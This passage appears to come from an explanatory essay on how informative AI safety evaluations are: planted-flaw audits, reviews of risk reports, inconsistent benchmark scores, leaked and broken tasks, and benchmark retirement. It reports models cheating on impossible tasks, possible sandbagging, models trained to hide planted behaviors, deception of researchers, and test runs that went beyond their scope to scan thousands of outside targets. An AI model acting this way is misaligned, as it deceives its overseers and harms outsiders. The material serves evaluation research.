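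In another case, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test of its hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Based on these runs, the true rate is probably between 11 and 35 percent. A small sample is enough to find a behavior that common, but only if the behavior can happen in the test. It can't happen in a sealed simulation, because there are no outsiders to affect.

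A model that recognizes a capability test could in principle do badly on purpose. That would undermine the conclusion that it lacks the capability, just as behaving well only because it recognizes a test would undermine a good alignment score.

### Planting flaws to see whether auditors find them

The Illinois group knew when each fault started, so anyone could calculate how much of each fault a detector caught. The nearest equivalent for alignment is to plant a flaw in a model and have auditors look for it without knowing what it is.

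In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They taught the behavior through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Each combination of behavior, teaching method and confession training produced one model.

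The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |
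| Chat, plus records of automated probing | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The best auditor missed the flaw in 42 percent of its audits, though every model it audited had one. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. On those models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and the auditor did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone.

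Success also depended on matching the tool to the flaw. One group of models was critical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of these models, an auditor that could only chat found the flaw in 1 of 16 audits, while auditors with some of the other tools found it 15 times. Fault 9 was likewise easy to detect only with the right variable. In a real audit nobody knows which flaw to look for, so choosing the right tool is partly luck.

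Adding tools can also do harm, as adding variables to the combined chart did. When given the records of automated probing, the auditor got better at finding models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 audits, up from 17). It got worse at finding models that secretly put animal welfare first (37 of 64, down from 60). Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors with these records explored less on their own.

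The success rates have no matching false-alarm rate. The auditor has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would report ten problems even in a healthy model. Some of the planted behaviors, such as flattery and deferring to users, are common enough in ordinary models that guesses made without questioning the model might include them. The 35.5 percent figure would be more informative next to the score for such guesses.

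There may also be some leakage, because Sheshadri's group developed its tools on 12 models with six of the behaviors, and the published results include at least some of those models.

These success rates could be too high or too low for real audits. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces inside a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor with more time might find more. Human auditors did better in a smaller 2025 trial, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had planted in one model. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent.

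Even rough rates help with interpreting a clean audit. The earlier rule for alarms has a counterpart for silence:

odds of a flaw after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the auditor never raises a false alarm.

| Auditor's detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
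|---|---|
| 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | 4.5% |
| 95.0% | 0.6% |

An auditor as good as the best one in the table would roughly halve the worry. To make the worry negligible, developers need an auditor close to the one in the last row, and they need to know that they have one.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

Anthropic's rating of the risk that its models' misalignment leads to catastrophe rose from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In March, METR (2026) had reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, partly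 because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR returned to the question in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

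The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. So the review is good evidence about how well Anthropic argued its case but weaker evidence about the models.

If the risk is low only because models aren't capable enough, that argument weakens as they improve, and the safety case has to rely more on evidence of alignment. Part of that evidence is circular. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case against severe hidden misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an alignment assessment of the current ones. If the earlier and current assessments share a blind spot, the two sources count as only one piece of evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness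 may be more common than it believes.

### A model that failed

Alignment evaluations do sometimes stop a release. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model also ignored instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account retold in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026).

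A failure like this is more informative than a pass. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test doesn't fail that test, so GPT-6.1 Astra either often didn't recognize the tests or misbehaved even when it did. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's evaluations can tell a worse model from a better one when the misbehavior is frequent and poorly hidden, much as a detector in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark can catch Fault 6. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flawed models have passed.

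The episode's implications for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, depend on how OpenAI dealt with the problem. If OpenAI changed the training and then tested the new model on fresh scenarios, a better result reflects a real improvement. If it trained on the same tests until the model passed, the model may only have learned those tests, which would be leakage.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

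A test can also separate models well and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used PCA to reduce the capability benchmark scores of dozens of models to one number per model, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could make a model more capable and report the higher safety scores as progress on safety.

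That comparison covers models and benchmarks from 2024 and earlier. A correlation also doesn't make a safety benchmark useless, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. But it is hard to attribute a higher score to safety work, because the score would have gone up without it.

The later work on evaluation awareness adds a more worrying explanation. If newer and more capable models are better at recognizing tests, their alignment scores could improve for that reason alone. When every new model scores better than the last, we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement is real progress and how much is better test recognition.

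GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the idea that alignment scores only track capability. It was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so a test that only tracked capability would have ranked it higher. But OpenAI's tests led the company to cancel it.

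## Are safety scores comparable from one model report to the next?

Most people who want to know whether a new AI model is more dangerous than the last one have to rely on its developer's own reports, called model cards or system cards. These reports give scores on dozens of tests, often next to the scores of earlier models. The scores are comparable only if the developer ran each test the same way every time, which often didn't happen. Anthropic, for example, has published three different scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on one hacking test.

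### One hacking test in four reports

That test is Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. One of the scores on the Cybench leaderboard is the share of tasks a model solves with no guidance on the intermediate steps. Four reports from 2025 and 2026 used the test as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Grok 4.1 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
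|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run, out of 40 | 39 | 39 | Not stated | 37 |
| Attempts per task | 30 | 30 | Not stated | 30 |
| Tools | Code editor, terminal, standard hacking software | Same | Not stated | Same |
| Token limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the score counts | Tasks solved at least once | Average success of one attempt | Tasks solved without guidance | Average success of one attempt |
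| Safeguards | Refusals did not lower scores | Same | Removed | Same as the other Claude models |
| Score | 56% (22 of 39) | 82% | 39% | 93% |

In May 2025 Anthropic reported success over 30 attempts, so a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. By November it was reporting the average success rate of a single attempt. If a model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts, its single-attempt rate is 5 percent, but its chance of at least one success in 30 is

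1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Opus 4 scored 56 percent under the generous rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 60 percent under the strict one. The different rules make the two scores look close, although Sonnet 4.5 was much better. In a separate post, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model performs about as well on Cybench as other leading models. But Grok 4.1 scored 39 percent, and Anthropic reported 82 percent for Opus 4.5 the same month. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Grok 4.1 was worse at hacking or xAI gave it fewer attempts, poorer tools or less time. Grok 4, the previous model, scored 43 percent, but on 40 tasks a 4-point gap is less than two tasks.

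### Three scores for one model

When Anthropic releases a new model, it reports the older models' scores again. It reported a Cybench score of 82 percent for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 79 percent in February 2026. By April, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it had cut the test to 35 tasks, and Opus 4.5 scored 89 percent, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the cybersecurity part of that card.

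| Report | Tasks run | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39 | 82% | Not yet released |
| February 2026 | 37 | 79% | 93% |
| April 2026 | 35 | 89% | 100% |

Anthropic left tasks out in the first two reports because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The missing tasks can't explain the changes on their own. A score of 82 percent on 39 tasks is equivalent to about 32 solved tasks, and 79 percent on 37 is equivalent to about 29. Removing two tasks can remove at most two successes, so even if Opus 4.5 had always solved both of them, its score on the rest would have been at least

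(0.815 × 39 − 2) / 37 = 80.5 percent

after allowing for rounding. The gap between that and 79 percent is small enough to be chance, if Anthropic ran the model again. With 37 tasks and 30 attempts at each, new attempts would typically move the average by up to about 1.2 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for the next change. If Opus 4.5 had always failed the two tasks that Anthropic dropped after February, its score on the remaining 35 would have been at most

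(0.795 × 37) / 35 = 84.0 percent

The reported 89 percent is 5 points higher. Either Anthropic changed something else, such as the prompts, the tools or the model's settings, or the scored tasks were not exactly the ones in the reports. Any of these changes would be legitimate. But someone who compared the November score for Opus 4.5 with the April score for Opus 4.6 would see a gap of 18 points, while the gap within the April report is 11.

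Anthropic's other hacking challenges drifted too. Its cards describe the same number of tasks each time, but the number scored is different:

| Type of challenge | Tasks described in all three cards | Scored for Opus 4 | Scored for Opus 4.5 | Scored for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Attacks on remote servers | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
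| Reverse engineering | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Networks | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Opus 4 solved 8 of 22 cryptography tasks, or 36 percent. If it failed all four of the tasks that later disappeared, its score on the newer set would be 44 percent. Anthropic appears to have copied the descriptions from one card to the next, since it announced the first time a Claude model solved a network challenge without assistance in both the May and November 2025 cards.

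### One virology test with two answer formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, asks about problems in laboratory procedures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how much the answer format affects scores on this test. When OpenAI asked its o3 and o1 models to choose one answer from a list, both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

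A difference of 9 points didn't show up in the easier format. Some of this may be due to guessing. If a question had five options, a model that guessed would be right 20 percent of the time in the easier format. In the harder one it would have to pick the right combination out of 31, so it would be right about 3 percent of the time. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it.

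The format also affects comparisons with people. xAI reports that Grok 4.1 scored 61 percent and human experts scored 22 percent. According to Reed and colleagues, the experts' score comes from the harder format. xAI calls the test multiple-choice without specifying the format, and it used only the questions without images. If Grok 4.1 had to choose only one answer, some of its 39-point lead comes from the format. The choice of format changed o1's score by 24 points.

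### How much elicitation can change a score

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Its effect on scores can be larger than the difference between one model and the next.

Anthropic tests whether models could speed up AI research partly by asking them to optimize a kernel, a small piece of code that does the heavy computation in a larger program. The score is how many times faster the code becomes. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup.

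Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 427-fold with an experimental one. The first result is just short of the 8-hour mark, and the second is far beyond the 40-hour mark. Opus 4.6 did substantially better across its attempts than Opus 4.5, but its best result with the standard scaffold was lower than the 252-fold speedup Opus 4.5 reached in November. A best result depends heavily on luck and on the number of attempts.

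The choice of scaffold didn't affect Anthropic's conclusion here, because the model's average was above the 100-fold threshold anyway. If the threshold had been 200-fold and the model had been judged on its best attempt, the scaffold would have determined whether it passed.

Alignment evaluations have the same problem. Anthropic revised its tests of reward hacking for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025. Reward hacking is using a shortcut that satisfies a task's checks without doing what the user wanted. One test gives models programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly and measures how often they cheat instead of giving up. Cheating rates rose when the new version used a simpler scaffold, because parts of the old one had discouraged cheating. Anthropic also ran the test with an added instruction to report unreasonable tasks instead of cheating.

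| Model | Cheated, no added instruction | Cheated, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 look equally bad without the instruction but are 55 points apart with it. Both sets of scores are relevant, since users sometimes give such instructions and sometimes don't. A report with only the scores without the instruction would not have shown that Opus 4 was much better at following such instructions.

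Anthropic advised readers to rely on comparisons between models and not to compare these rates with those in earlier cards. It could give that advice because it had tested its older models on the new version. xAI had a similar problem when it found that its earlier scores on a test of harmful requests covered only the English prompts, although the test has six languages. It published a corrected score for Grok 4.1 and warned that this score wasn't comparable with the old ones. But it gave no corrected score for Grok 4, so readers can't tell from the report whether the newer model refuses more often.

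### What broken and leaked tasks do to a score

So far the tasks themselves have been sound. Some tasks are impossible to pass, for example because the test rejects correct answers. Others have leaked into the model's training data. Let u be the share of tasks that nobody can pass, l the share that have leaked, and p the model's success rate on the rest. If the model passes every leaked task, its score is

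score = (1 − u − l) × p + l

If 15 percent of tasks are impossible and 5 percent have leaked, a model that can do 90 percent of the sound tasks scores 77 percent, and one that can do half of them scores 45 percent. Their scores differ by 32 points, although their success rates on the sound tasks differ by 40.

An impossible task lowers every model's score equally, just as an undetectable fault lowers every detector's average, so the ranking doesn't change. But a leaked task raises the scores only of models trained on it, so a worse model can rank above a better one.

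OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, each checked by three engineers. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests that it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company released the set as part of its work on severe risks, to measure how well models could work on their own.

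In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
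| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score was 80.9 percent.

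But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best published score had gained in the previous six months. In one case, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added a parameter that the hidden tests required and the description did not.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence of leakage, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks leaked, so nobody can correct the old scores.

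OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers found flaws in 34.1 percent. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the main flaw was weak tests that let incomplete answers pass. The other 24.7 percent should have been very hard to pass, which would limit an honest score to roughly 75 percent, but the best models had reached 80.3 percent. Either the models guessed or remembered what some of the tests required, or the reviewers were too strict about some tasks.

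### When a flawed task is part of a safety decision

SWE-bench Verified also served as a rule-out test at Anthropic. In the same month as OpenAI's audit, Anthropic reported how Opus 4.6 had done on the 45 tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. To reach the threshold, a model had to solve more than half of them on average over 10 trials, meaning more than 22.5. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24. (Ten whole numbers can't have an average with two decimals, so the trials must have differed somehow from this description.)

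If three of the 45 tasks were impossible, the result would change, because 21.24 out of 42 is 50.6 percent, which is above the threshold. Anthropic calls the 45 tasks valid, so it may already have removed some broken ones. Leaked tasks would instead inflate the score, and OpenAI's audit found signs of leakage in Anthropic's previous model. The margin is too small to tell which side of the threshold Opus 4.6 was really on. Anthropic had other evidence about how well the model could work on its own, including a staff survey and records of how engineers used it.

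In November 2025, Anthropic audited one of its own safety tests, a kernel task with two extra versions that banned certain kinds of optimization. It found that its elicitation scaffold, which repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, often led the model to break the ban. The grading program didn't reject these answers, so the scores were too high and measured a mixture of skill and willingness to disobey. Anthropic dropped both versions and kept only the original task, which had no restrictions.

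In this case, better elicitation made the test less accurate. The scaffold was meant to bring out the model's full ability, but it also exposed a flaw in the grader. Because the test measured dangerous capabilities, the flaw made the model look more dangerous than it was, which is the safer direction for an error.

Audits can also change scores after a developer has published them. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. Better checks had found nine more answers that the model got by unintended means, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The correction is tiny, but any copy of the score made in February is now out of date.

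### Cyber tests that were connected to the internet

Sometimes a report describes the protocol as its authors understood it, but the test ran under different conditions. For example, the tests behind the four Claude break-ins were supposed to have no internet access but had it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the environments. Neither company knew that the machines were online until Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, according to Anthropic's September account, so the mistake went unnoticed for about six months.

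Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, could have exposed the problem sooner. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The internet connection could have distorted scores in either direction. A model with internet access can raise its score by looking up techniques and downloading tools that the protocol was meant to exclude. A setup mistake can also make a task impossible. In two of the incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the machine it was supposed to attack and went looking for others, and in one it scanned about 9,000 targets. If the intended machine was out of reach, the run would have counted as a model failure even though no model could have passed. Anthropic has since added a test to its pre-release checks that deliberately has no solution within the permitted systems.

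We don't know how many scores this affected, because Anthropic searched for break-ins, and a model that used the connection only to read a web page would not have counted as an incident. Forgetting to change the Tennessee Eastman simulator's random seed has a similar effect, because the paper then describes runs as independent when they were not.

### What a report should contain

The most detailed standard for such reports is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological weapons. A report should include the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version and the active safeguards. It should also describe the elicitation, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the result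 and how human experts performed. The last group of criteria covers interpretation, including what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported. A developer could fully satisfy it with a test full of broken questions, though readers would be more likely to notice them.

Reed and colleagues, all of whom also worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but not the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not confidence intervals. No report included an example question, full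 details of elicitation or a description of the results that would have changed its conclusion.

These figures probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed's group chose companies whose reports were already among the most detailed. It is also a little unfair to judge the three companies against STREAM, which came out after their reports. xAI's Grok 4.1 report, published three months after STREAM, gives human scores for most of its biology tests and confirms that safeguards were off, but it leaves out the number of questions in those tests, the number of runs and any measure of uncertainty.

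### What error bars would add

STREAM asks for uncertainty estimates because the tests are small. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks. If we treat the 39 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for each model runs from about 41 to 71 percent, so equal scores don't show that the models were equally good at hacking. Anthropic's other results suggest that they weren't, since Opus 4 solved more challenges than Sonnet 4 in each of the five categories for which Anthropic gave scores.

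Repeating each task 30 times gives no information about tasks outside the set, and the same is true of repeating scenarios in an alignment evaluation. A report with an error bar therefore has to state whether the bar covers repeated attempts, the choice of tasks, or both.

A protocol can be described fully in a few sentences. For the hacking test ExploitBench, Anthropic explains that every model ran on the same software with a limit of 300 turns. Each model had three trials with the basic prompt and three with extra prompts about using the turns well. Anthropic sent its results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

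Some outside testers publish similar details. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and reported that the filter for biological content was off. According to *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, the organization follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Two of STREAM's authors also work at SecureBio, so its reporting is weak evidence that standards have spread beyond the people who write them.

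### Why developers withhold details

McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help someone misuse a model. Reed and colleagues suggest several other reasons why reports leave things out, though these are their guesses and not explanations from the companies:

| Missing detail | Possible reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions | They could help an attacker, or leak into training data | Black out the sensitive parts and publish only one question |
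| Elicitation methods | They could help an attacker, or be commercially valuable | Give them to an independent organization that confirms publicly that the testing was sound |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together | Publish a provisional list and revise it when necessary |

The first reply is convincing, because OpenAI published redacted questions in 2024. The third is reasonable too. Anthropic already publishes thresholds for many of its individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a decision.

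Another, simpler reason is lack of time. Developers test models under commercial deadlines, and Anthropic names timing as a reason for skipping Cybench tasks. This doesn't excuse leaving out the number of attempts or the answer format, since reporting them takes one line.

The second reply, confirmation by an independent organization, depends on what that organization can check. It works well for facts such as which prompts a developer used, but less well when everyone involved shares a mistaken belief about the test. Before July 2026, either Anthropic or Irregular could have honestly but wrongly confirmed that the hacking tests ran without internet access. To catch that error, the outside organization would have had to inspect the machines or read the logs.

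## How can safety evaluations be kept informative as models improve?

Six routine steps would prevent most of the ways a benchmark ages. Each addresses a problem that has appeared both on the simulated plant and in tests of AI models.

| Step | Failure on the simulated plant | Failure in AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Check that every task can be solved and every target behavior detected | Faults 3, 9 and 15 leave traces too small for most detectors | Broken programming tasks, audits that miss planted flaws |
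| Publish trivial baselines and human results | An untrained network outranked 16 trained ones | Human virology scores from a different answer format |
| Freeze and number each version | Two different Fault 21s | Three Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Split by independent unit and keep a private portion | Overlapping windows in training and test sets | Models that can recite the original bug fixes |
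| Report per task as well as on average | Averages over 17, 18, 20 or 21 faults | Averages over 39, 37 or 35 tasks |
| Fix retirement rules in advance | Researchers dropped three faults after methods failed on them | Both newest models solve the hardest range every time |

### Checking tasks and graders

The best evidence that a task can be solved is that someone has solved it honestly, using only the description the model gets. A stored answer that passes the grader isn't enough. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came with such an answer, the original programmers' fix, but OpenAI's reviewers still found dozens of tasks whose tests required details missing from the description.

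METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes such an overhaul. METR changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy shortcuts, and added only tasks that had passed its quality checks.

In an alignment evaluation, testers can do the equivalent check by planting the behavior and seeing whether the test finds it. Sheshadri's group did this with whole models, but checking a grader takes much less work. Suppose testers add 50 transcripts with known misbehavior to those a grading model reads, and it flags 45 of the 50. Its detection rate is about 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 78 to 97 percent. Testers can then use this measured rate as s, the share of bad outcomes they notice, in the limit 3/(n × s). The planted transcripts need to include subtle cases, or the grader will look better than it is.

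Trivial baselines also take little work to run. On a test that counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so testers also need to include harmless requests. Measuring human performance takes much more work. METR's revised suite has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or longer, so timing one expert on each would take at least 248 hours of skilled work. This is probably one reason many human times for long tasks are estimates.

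### Freezing versions and holding tasks back

Once a version of an evaluation has a number, nobody should change its tasks, software or scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* follows this practice by keeping version 1.0, from March 2025, on the same page as version 1.1, along with the analysis code and raw data.

A benchmark should get a new version number when its scoring changes, even if its tasks stay the same. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) updates a set of 113 long programming tasks by grading each model's code in a clean, isolated environment and removing flaky tests. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those in the first version, which readers can check because the maintainers kept the two sets of results separate.

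The number has to cover the analysis as well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, and older models' by less. METR adds that such choices matter more as its suite saturates. If a safety rule required extra protections above a 9-hour horizon, a 20 percent correction would move a model from 10 hours to 8 and out of the rule's scope, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed.

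In AI testing, the equivalent of splitting by run is splitting by independent unit, which is the software project for coding tasks, the network for hacking tasks and the scenario for alignment tests. A developer who tunes prompts on half the tasks from one project and tests on the other half will overestimate how well the model does on a new project.

Keeping some units private also makes leakage measurable. The designers of SWE-bench Pro kept a set of tasks from other projects out of public view, alongside the 731 public ones. If a model scores 80 percent on 100 public tasks and 65 percent on 100 private ones of the same difficulty, the typical error in the difference is

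√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) = 0.062

so the 15-point gap is 2.4 times the error, which is fairly good evidence of leakage. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

A private test set doesn't stay private forever. If testers run it on a model that the developer hosts, the questions pass through the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complied.

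If each report had included per-task results, anyone could have cleared up the puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5's three Cybench scores by computing the model's average on the tasks that the reports shared.

### When to retire a test

LiveBench, a 2024 collection of questions drawn from recent competitions and papers, was designed to have all its questions replaced every six months. Most evaluations have no such plan. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after an audit, but the scores had already been misleading for a while.

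A rule for retiring a dangerous-capability evaluation has to leave time to build its replacement. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, about as long as models' cyber time horizons took to double. One workable rule would be to start on the next version when the best model passes 30 percent of the tasks, run both versions side by side once the new one is ready, and stop using the old one to rule out dangerous capabilities when any model passes 80 percent. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them before anyone knows which model they will affect.

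Developers should keep running old alignment tests as they add new ones, because a new model can behave worse than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and an old test may catch this. The oldest tests are also the most likely to have leaked into training data, though. Repeating an old hacking test adds little, because once a model passes it, its successors will probably pass too.

### Linking an old version to a new one

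Replacing a test interrupts the record of scores over time if the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Maintainers can make the two sets of scores comparable by running some models on both versions and working out how to convert one score into the other.

Suppose the maintainers of a 100-task hacking test write a harder version, and five older models take both. The numbers are invented.

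| Model | Old version | New version | Odds of success, old | Odds of success, new | Old odds / new odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| B | 42% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.29 |
| C | 55% | 25% | 1.22 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| D | 66% | 46% | 1.94 | 0.85 | 2.28 |
| E | 78% | 50% | 3.55 | 1.00 | 3.55 |

If both versions measure the same skill, the new one should divide every model's odds by roughly the same factor. The five factors vary, but they don't rise or fall steadily as the models get better. To average them, take logarithms:

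(ln 3.14 + ln 2.29 + ln 3.67 + ln 2.28 + ln 3.55) / 5 = 1.07

and e^1.07 is 2.9, so the new version divides the odds by about 2.9.

The five logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the standard error of their average is 0.23/√5, or 0.10. With only five models, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from 0.79 to 1.36 in logarithms, which corresponds to a factor between 2.2 and 3.9.

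Suppose the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 percent on the old version. A score of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 2.9 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, so the equivalent threshold on the new version is 58 percent. Because the link between the versions is uncertain, the threshold could be anywhere from 51 to 65 percent. Missing a dangerous model is worse than adding unneeded safeguards, so a cautious developer would use 51 percent.

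If a new model takes only the new version and scores 70 percent, its odds of 2.33 convert to 6.8 on the old version, or a score of 87 percent. This estimate is less certain than the link, with an interval from 77 to 93 percent, because any single model can differ from the average factor, as the original five did. The new model is also stronger than all five, so the conversion assumes that the factor stays the same beyond the range tested.

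Using fewer models saves money but makes the link much less precise. With two models and the same scatter, the interval would extend 12.7 standard errors on each side, and the factor could be 8 times too high or too low.

### Why a saturated version can't be linked

Suppose the maintainers had waited until current models had nearly mastered the old version, and only then wrote a much harder one.

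| Model | Old version | New version | Old odds / new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 97% | 35% | 60 |
| G | 99% | 48% | 107 |
| H | 99% | 55% | 81 |
| I | 100% | 60% | No limit |
| J | 100% | 74% | No limit |

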